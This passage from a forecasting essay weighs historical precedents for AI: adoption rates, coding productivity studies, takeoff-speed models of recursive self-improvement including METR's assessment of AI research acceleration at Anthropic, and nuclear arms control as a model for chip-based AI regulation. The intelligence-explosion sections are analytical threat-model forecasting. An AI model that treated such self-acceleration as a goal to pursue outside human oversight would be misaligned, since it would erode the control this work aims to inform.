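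Price also accounts for part of the gap. In 1981 a personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars, so households considered the purchase carefully. People can open a free AI account in a minute on a device they already own. Adoption of 40 percent for AI therefore reflects much less commitment than 20 percent did for the PC, and it is weaker evidence that large economic effects will soon follow.

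### Regular use

The Stanford page reports that nearly 90 percent of people who use generative AI use it weekly, but only a quarter use it daily. Since 62 percent of US adults use it at all, a little over half use it weekly and about 15 percent daily. Owners of electric motors had no such gap between adoption and regular use, because they had paid for the motors and their machines would not run without them.

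Estimates of workplace AI use differ widely because surveys measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two of them. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18 percent of US firms were using AI at the end of 2025. In the survey run by Bick, Blandin and Deming, about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. These figures can both be right, because a survey of firms counts a bakery with four staff the same as a bank with forty thousand, and an employee can use a chatbot without the firm having adopted AI. The share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, after which the Census Bureau changed its method.

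The newest surveys of workers disagree on whether AI use at work is rising. According to the Stanford page, Gallup and the Bick group both show it still climbing toward 50 percent, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall. The Bick group's figures are probably the best for comparison with older technologies, because they come from a nationally representative survey that the group repeats every quarter.

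*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers and firms in the United States and Europe. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* reports that, in these results, 43 percent of US workers were using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with an average of 32 percent in Germany, France, Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. Workers in all seven countries could use the same chatbots on much the same devices, so availability can't explain much of that gap. Employers, kinds of work and habits are more likely causes, and these are what the electricity precedent is about.

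The history of electricity is a poor guide to when regular use of AI will spread, but it does show why the choice of adoption measure matters. Hours of use and the tasks people use AI for are better indicators of its economic effects than the share of people who have ever tried it.

### Reorganization

Programming is the best place to look for reorganization because programmers took up AI early, face few regulations, and use tools that record each step of their work. These steps include the *commit*, a set of changes saved with a short description; the *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the main code; and the *release*, a packaged version that users can install.

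In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using AI privately. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

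| Measure | Level after adopting all three, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by a chain in which people still have to do some of the links. They estimate how well AI output can stand in for human effort with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A σ well above 1 means that more of one can largely replace the other, and a σ near 0 means that neither is much use alone. Their estimate is 0.25. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how strong a limit that is:

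Y = (½ A^ρ + ½ H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where the symbols have these meanings:

- Y is final output.
- A is the work that AI supplies, and H is human effort. Both start at 1.
- ρ (rho) is another way of writing σ. When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3.

If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If A rises tenfold, output rises by 26 percent, and no further increase in A gets it noticeably higher. (The equal weights of one half are an assumption made for the example. The full model applies the same idea at every stage from code to release.)

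The ceiling exists only while people keep doing their part of the work. Demirer and colleagues say it may loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later stages. Their elasticity, estimated from the tools of 2022 to 2026, is itself a precedent that may not hold for later tools. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule while putting twice as much into each one. But evidence from app stores supports the smaller figure. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four stores they studied (Apple, Google Play, Chrome and SourceForge), but people's use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which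 may account for much of the benefit.

An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code? (2026)*, found a similar gap. It estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers contributed to GitHub, but that this had raised quarterly output by only 3.6 percent.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per developer changed very little at first and reached roughly double in the tenth month. Each developer produced about 12 percent more on starting to use AI, and then improved with practice. Comparing each developer's output over time, and adjusting for whatever affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 50 percent to AI.

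A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but he and colleagues found that the added pull requests had become larger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is still uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start. The firm was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending. A pull request is a middle stage in the chain that Demirer and colleagues measured, so the doubling doesn't show that the company's customers got twice as much software.

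They also found that the gains were concentrated in repositories (separate stores of code) that the company had created since 2022 and barely present in the old ones, some of which date back to 2012. This looks a lot like Devine's factories, where owners adopted the new layout in new buildings and left the old ones as they were. It suggests that one cause of the delay in electrification, the unwillingness to scrap working plant, did carry over to AI.

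The company can add new "plant" much faster than a manufacturer in 1910 could add factory buildings, though. Between 2024 and 2026 it went from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000, adding at least as many in two years as in the previous twelve. The old code still matters, since the firm's core product runs on it and the total grew only from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million. But a delay that comes from waiting for old plant to wear out should be shorter where new plant is this cheap.

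The other finding concerns review, which Narayanan and Kapoor place in the layer of the sandwich that resists AI. As pull requests multiplied, the load on each reviewer doubled. Within months of the order, automated tools were reviewing more of the code than people were, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did fixes after merging. This is some evidence that AI can help to reorganize the work around itself, which electric motors could not do. The company may also have lost some understanding of its own code, which could cause problems later. Ten months is too short to tell, since developers only reverse mistakes that somebody has noticed.

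The software industry is probably among the fastest to adopt AI. Its products are files, its workers like new tools, and its mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes in a hospital. Forty years now looks far too long an estimate for a software company. In other industries, the electricity precedent still deserves weight, because much of the work of reorganizing remains and the people doing it also have other work. To estimate the time for hospitals or banks, a forecaster could start with how old their main record systems are and how often they replace them, then ask how much of the replacement work AI is already doing.

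## Moore's law, chain reactions and the speed of AI takeoff

At most firms, the software that AI helps to write goes to customers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals use much of theirs to make the next AI system. Factory motors had no such feedback loop. People who forecast takeoff speed disagree about how much difference the loop makes, though both sides argue from history. Some expect progress to continue at about its usual pace, and others expect it to speed up until years of progress fit into months.

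### What people take each precedent to predict

Moore's law is the precedent for steady progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. The paper measures effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough head count. It reports the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the economy as a whole. Forecasters who reason from this record expect AI systems that do research to supply the extra effort needed each year just to maintain the pace of progress.

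The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three modes of growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 900 in the farming mode and every 6 in the industrial mode. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to one or two weeks, and Hanson thought the record weakly suggested that such a mode could arrive within a century. On this precedent, growth across the whole economy would suddenly speed up and then settle at a new steady rate. But the record contains only two jumps, and the output figures for early periods are little more than guesses based on population.

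The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued with Hanson since 2008 about how fast AI will take off. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between them in 2011 and scheduled another, with a new panel, for October 2026 (notes for Patel's podcast episode *Noam Brown*, 2026). One of Yudkowsky's precedents is the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each splitting atom caused, on average, about 1.0006 others to split, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have died out if the stack had been a few layers shorter. People use the story to predict that AI research will look unremarkable until it reaches a threshold, when a tiny further improvement will set off rapid progress.

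Yudkowsky's other precedent is human evolution. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced them in several million years without stronger selection pressure than before. Yet only humans built cities and reactors. He concludes that extra intelligence does not bring sharply diminishing returns.

The researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so it is no surprise that they are bad at both. The jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans may show what happens when a process starts to reward something it had ignored. AI companies have been trying to build useful intelligence all along, and this difference weakens the precedent a good deal.

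### One equation for all of them

Economists who study research often use some version of this equation:

growth of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- A is the technology's level, such as transistors per chip or the efficiency of AI software. Growth is its percentage rate of increase.
- S is research effort.
- c is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- λ (lambda) is how well research divides among more people. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
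- β (beta) is how much harder each further improvement gets as the technology advances.

Under Moore's law, research productivity, A^(−β), fell every year, and research effort, S, rose just fast enough to make up for it. The chip industry could keep raising S because it could hire from a growing and better educated population outside the industry.

Now let AI do the research, and hold the number of chips fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

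growth of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate of A rises as A rises if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, and falls if they are below 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Suppose λ = 1. If r = 1.4, β is 0.71 and each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last. If r = 0.7, β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long.

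The chain reaction is a good precedent for a threshold but a poor one for what happens on either side of it. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled at a constant pace above the threshold and died out below it. AI research would double faster and faster with r above 1, and would continue but slow down with r below 1.

The claim that S always came from outside also needs a qualification. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World population growth did speed up as the population grew, until about the 1960s, when families in richer countries were having fewer children and the loop broke. The loop in AI research therefore has a precedent, but the earlier loop stopped because one link in it changed.

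### The answer depends on the precedent

A forecaster can estimate β from historical data. Bloom and his coauthors define research productivity as A's growth rate divided by S. With λ = 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A grows. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while transistor counts grew by about 35 percent, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the US economy since the 1930s, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while output per unit of labor and capital grew by roughly 1.65 percent, so β is about 3.1.

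The table shows the equation's results for both values and for the two worked above. The last column assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and that the first doubling takes six months.

| Source of β | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 times | 13 months |
| Example | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.82 times | 21 months |
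| Example | 1.43 | 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5 years |
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 0.32 | 4.3 times | 220 years |

People who expect steady progress favor Moore's law as a precedent, yet here it implies the fastest takeoff of all. A rough count confirms the value of r, since chips went through about 22 doublings while research effort went through a little more than 4, or about 5 doublings of the technology for each doubling of effort. Progress was steady only because research effort grew slowly and its growth was not driven by the chips themselves. If chips had designed their own successors, and everything else in the equation had held, progress would have been explosive.

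The two values of β differ so much partly because A measures transistors per chip in one case and, in the other, how much the whole economy produces from the same labor and capital. Doubling the first is a much smaller achievement than doubling the second. For takeoff, A should be something whose doubling also doubles research effort. Chips are therefore a better precedent than the economy, because more computing per dollar means more AI researchers. But chips aren't software, so it would be better to estimate r from the record of software.

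### Estimates for AI software

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought chose a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, for their takeoff model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). On that basis, they thought that fully automating AI research with AI would probably fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

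Because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, they leave open which side the true value is on, just as a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for R0 × θ would not show whether a new virus will spread. Their more serious weakness is that they come from years in which researchers were getting more computing power for experiments as well as more colleagues. When two inputs grow together, an estimate based on only one of them attributes the effect of both to that one.

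### Experiments need computing power

An AI researcher with a new idea has to test it, usually by training a model, and that takes chips. Better software can let the same chips run more researchers, but the number of chips stays fixed until somebody buys more. AI research can't replace chips as an input, and the equation includes them in S rather than showing them separately.

The simplest repair is to let research effort depend on labor and experiments equally, so that S is the square root of labor times computing power. If labor quadruples while the chips stay the same, S only doubles. That halves λ, and with it r. A measured r of 1.4 becomes 0.7, which is on the other side of the threshold. (With λ at 0.5 and β still at 0.71, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long as the last, a gentler slowdown than in the table.)

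Erdil goes further and thinks labor and experiments may be poor substitutes for each other, as coding and the later stages of shipping software are in the study by Demirer and colleagues. In that case, there is a limit to what extra thinking can achieve. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In one version, their estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labor can largely replace experiments. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, the estimate was about zero, which means that labor can't replace experiments at all. Neither result deserves much confidence, because the data cover only four AI companies from 2014 to 2024.

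Forethought answers that more efficient software also lets experiments use less computing power, since researchers can train a model as good as last year's on fewer chips. Better researchers can also choose better experiments and catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing. Whether this is enough depends on how often results from small experiments hold in large ones, and the AI companies know much more about that than outsiders do.

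Even if r is below 1, progress need not return to its old pace, because companies keep buying chips. Suppose r is 0.7 and research effort grows by 10 percent a year independently of software progress. Software then improves by 7 percent a year. If AI does the research instead, and the number of chips running it grows by the same 10 percent, better software also adds research effort, so software improves by r/(1 − r) times 10 percent, or about 23 percent a year. That is more than three times the earlier rate, but it stays constant. An observed speed-up therefore doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, which affects how to interpret the latest evidence.

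### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR staff interviewed about fifteen people at the company and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. One team member declined a job offer that Anthropic made during talks with the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

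Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous and that the headline rests on more than benchmarks. The figures vary widely.

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
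| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models or method. METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

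METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

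Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic removed it because it could help other developers speed up. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The dispute about r is mostly about bottlenecks, and the public has METR's verdict on them but not the evidence for it.

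The published part still counts against a simple forecast of steady progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders could miss the change because the scores of released models show a single jump, with much the same pace before and after it. Only the models that Anthropic had not released show that the faster pace lasted.

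### How much faster the researchers are working

Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling the work of its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the arithmetic. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. Capability grows through better software and through more computing power for training. If the growth in training power stays the same, software alone has to supply the entire speed-up. If software used to supply half of the progress, it must now improve three times as fast. If it supplied two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast.
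2. Since AI may account for only part of the speed-up, Cotra takes two to three times as the range for software.
3. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Each improvement also uses up some of the easy ideas, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labor every month. Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right. When an earlier survey suggested a fourfold gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

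Code is easier to count, and Anthropic's output of code has risen eightfold. But METR (2026), in a note from July, showed that this figure fits two quite different situations. In the first, coding has become at least 23 times faster, and researchers spend about a third as much time on it as before, or less, because they are held up by everything else they do. In the second, coding has sped up much less, and researchers produce more code because extra code is worth a lot to them. The two situations imply different futures, since further gains in coding would be worth little in the first.

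METR's 80 percent estimate also faces a serious challenge from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become several times more productive would have a strong incentive to give them several times as many chips. Using Greenblatt's estimate that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, he finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A quick calculation gives a similar result. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

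Even if AI made the extra chips worth buying, a takeoff that needs more chips at every turn of the feedback loop can go no faster than companies can buy and install them.

Cotra warns in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. The warning depends on that compounding, but METR's result shows only that Anthropic's pace went up, not that it is still going up or would do so without more chips. An r of 0.7 would also double the pace during the years in which AI takes over the research.

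### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

Dwarkesh Patel prominently argued for slower timelines until this autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's finding, he cites the companies' own figures. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" over 26 percent of the company's AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February.

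The essay's main precedent, only a few months old, is how quickly AI went from school competitions to famous open problems in mathematics. Patel grants that AI has been better at settling well-posed questions than at posing new ones. This is a limitation in mathematics, where the aim is understanding, but AI companies mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model, so skill at well-posed questions covers nearly everything they need. Patel also thinks many improvements could come from persistently connecting existing ideas. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they published it in 2017, since they already had the main components.

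The fifth of the six checklist questions, about what was freely available in the precedent, is especially useful here. A computer can check a proof with few resources, but checking a training recipe can take thousands of chips for weeks, and a recipe that works in a small model can fail in a large one. The mathematics precedent therefore shows what AI can do when ideas are easy to test, and offers little evidence about AI research if testing is the bottleneck, as Erdil and Tadepalli think. The transformer example is evidence against their view, because if the components lay unused for two years, the obstacle in that case was a shortage of thinking.

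*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a reader's complaint that people who use AI at work every day see no sign of such self-improvement. Patel had argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and still held that view about office work in general. But that view is about adoption, while recursive self-improvement depends on a few research teams that have strong reasons to work around the models' weaknesses.

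Erdil's skepticism comes partly from a different reading of history. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier podcast episode, he and Besiroglu argued that more horsepower was only one part of the Industrial Revolution. Farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together, and they expected "very smart" AI to be likewise one change among many. This is a good reason to doubt that a few laboratories could transform the economy on their own, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could speed up their own research, which needs far fewer of those changes.

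Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than expected when they debated on the podcast in late November. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50, a gap both thought fairly small in practical terms. Erdil was the skeptic in the debate, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but the precedent of steady progress would almost rule out an outcome to which even he gave a 20 percent chance.

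Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, which will be easy to check. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions are specific, but they test how broad AI's abilities have become, and they could come true whether or not AI research has started to accelerate itself.

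### The measurement that would show it

The useful measurement is how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes, alongside the growth in experiment chips and research staff. Software efficiency doubles when training a model to a fixed level of ability takes half as much computing power. The three possibilities differ as follows.

| What is happening | Successive doublings of software efficiency |
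|---|---|
| The precedent of steady progress holds | Back to the old length once chips and staff grow at their old rates |
| The loop helps, but r is below 1 | Shorter than they used to be, then constant while chips keep growing at a steady rate |
| r is above 1 | Shorter each time, even without extra chips |

Four doublings would be much stronger evidence than one, given that METR's benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips and the first doubling took six months, the fourth would take about 3.3 months at r = 1.4 and nearly 15 months at r = 0.7. No plausible measurement error could hide that difference. The test requires a fixed stock of chips because a company that triples its experiment budget every year could see doubling times shrink even with r well below 1.

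Existing public measures fall short of this. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines and hyperbolic curves, the shape that r above 1 produces, to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. But reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be responsible, and their arrival may be a one-time improvement. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, makes a similar case about the length of tasks that AI can complete. It estimated that this length was growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models.

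Benchmarks are also becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR says that Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models already getting most of the answers right. A measure of efficiency at a fixed level of ability is less affected, since researchers can raise the level as models improve. They should date each model from the day its developer's staff could use it, because that is when it starts to help with the next one.

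METR saw Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress, but they are among the material the company removed. Publishing the numbers outsiders need would reveal less to competitors than publishing the methods behind them. A company could set the length of one past doubling at 100, then publish the lengths of later doublings on that scale and the growth of its experiment chips on another, without revealing those methods.

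## Nuclear weapons, the internet and the regulation of AI

AI companies are unlikely to publish how fast their software is improving unless a government makes them. Forecasts of what governments will do about AI mostly rest on two conflicting precedents. Governments put nuclear weapons under treaties and inspections, but in the 1990s the United States chose to leave the internet largely unregulated.

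### How nuclear control came about

The US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, a declassified assessment from 1961, lists what a country needs to build a bomb, which is uranium, a way to turn it into bomb material, and people who can design the weapon. Making the bomb material is the hard part. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain an explosion, and in the 1940s separating it took enormous factories. The alternative, plutonium, has to be made in a reactor. Bomb material is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce input that lets outsiders monitor or withhold a technology. The material is radioactive, the plants that make it are hard to hide, and other countries can detect a test explosion from thousands of miles away.

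Two other circumstances favored control. Governments owned the technology, so negotiators did not have to overrule an industry. And the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger.

All three conditions held in 1946, but the first attempt at international control still failed. That March, a US government committee proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how the financier Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations in June, after adding penalties that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban the bomb first, discuss enforcement afterward and keep the veto. Neither side compromised, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

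Better wording would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes.

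The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept theirs and promised to work toward disarmament. The others renounced the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined.

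Between 1946 and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, uranium had become no scarcer and the memory of Hiroshima had faded. Hatz cites an explanation from the RAND researcher Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. A French adviser to the UN talks supplied some evidence for this in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), recalling that the Soviet Union had proposed something very similar to the treaty in 1947, without success. If he was right, the idea was available two decades before the superpowers wanted it. Their common interest was probably the deciding factor, and the scarcity of bomb material then made the agreement enforceable.

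In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved believed they could not stop it, and the IAEA did not exist until 1957. Governments finally adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

### Kennedy's forecast of 25 nuclear powers

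In *The President's News Conference* of March 21, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time. By the end of 1975, six had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built bombs without announcing it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

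In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts of nuclear proliferation and found them far more pessimistic than what happened. The early forecasts assumed that countries able to build a bomb intended to. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it could. A study that year by the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry to name 12 countries that could have a few bombs within five years, but only France and China did.

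Others were already looking at motives. In 1962 the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox listed ten countries that could build a bomb by about 1971 and described the mood in each. In eight, the mood was against building one. They estimated that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, yet it had not done so, which already contradicted Healey.

Kennedy gave the public only a number, but he had better information. A month before the press conference, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent him a memo listing eight possible new nuclear powers within a decade and rating how much each wanted the bomb. China rated high, Israel moderate to high and West Germany moderate. The other five (Sweden, India, Australia, Japan and South Africa) were low or unclear. Of the eight, probably only China and Israel had the bomb ten years later. The ratings were less useful over a longer period,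 because India and South Africa later built bombs and Egypt, which also rated moderate to high, never did.

The forecast may have failed because it worked as a warning, like the one about the ozone layer. Kennedy said "unless we are successful" because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he signed a partial ban that year. By 1965 a presidential committee was advising, in the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, that a major effort could stop or slow the spread. O'Neil attributes the restraint to the norms that the treaty promoted, American promises to defend allies, and leaders' moral aversion to the bomb. The first two were partly the result of policy. But most of the countries on Beaton and Maddox's list were already unwilling to build the bomb in 1962, six years before the treaty, so alarm can't explain all of the restraint.

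Canada's decision not to build a nuclear bomb shows that ability is not intention, but it is weak evidence that many countries and companies will hold back from powerful AI. Canada gave up very little, because a bomb has no commercial use and the United States was already protecting Canada. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose software that its hospitals, banks and army all want.

### What carries over to AI

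Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to address four problems: how governments handle a new technology in its first years, how rival powers compete, what international institutions to build, and how to regulate safety at home.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Heavy, radioactive material | Software that anyone can copy |
| Speed | Decades between major changes | New models every few months |
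| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Verification | Plants and tests are hard to hide | Dangerous work can look like ordinary computing |
| Agreement on the danger | Two destroyed cities | Experts disagree |

All five differences make control harder, but Zaidi and Dafoe mention two that make it easier. The great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, while today's know far more and have more to gain from each other. Private ownership can also make control easier in some ways. A government can't simply order a company to stop, as it could a weapons laboratory, but a company has to obey courts, satisfy insurers and answer lawsuits, which no weapons laboratory had to do.

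Hatz replies to critics that the uses of nuclear history described in the first section don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead, however little AI resembles uranium. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good defense of studying nuclear history to design policy, but it doesn't help someone estimate how likely a treaty is, since a proposal can be worth discussing and still have almost no chance of being adopted.

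### Chips in place of uranium

The most developed proposal treats advanced computer chips as the new chokepoint. Hatz describes Sastry and colleagues (2024) as arguing that governments can track and withhold chips, unlike data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain. Baker (2023) studied how inspectors verified nuclear treaties and concluded that an AI treaty need not be harder to verify, provided governments develop the methods early and check hardware instead of software.

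Regulating AI by controlling chips depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large numbers of advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues concede two weaknesses in the approach. Chips give off no radiation, so they are easier to hide than uranium. And anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can copy it and run it with far fewer chips than it took to train, whereas each new bomb needs its own fissile material.

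A third weakness is that software keeps getting more efficient. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. If a model needs ten times that amount today, a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 3.3 doublings, would let a company train an equally capable model at the threshold. That would take a little over three years if efficiency doubles every year, or about 20 months if it doubles every six months.

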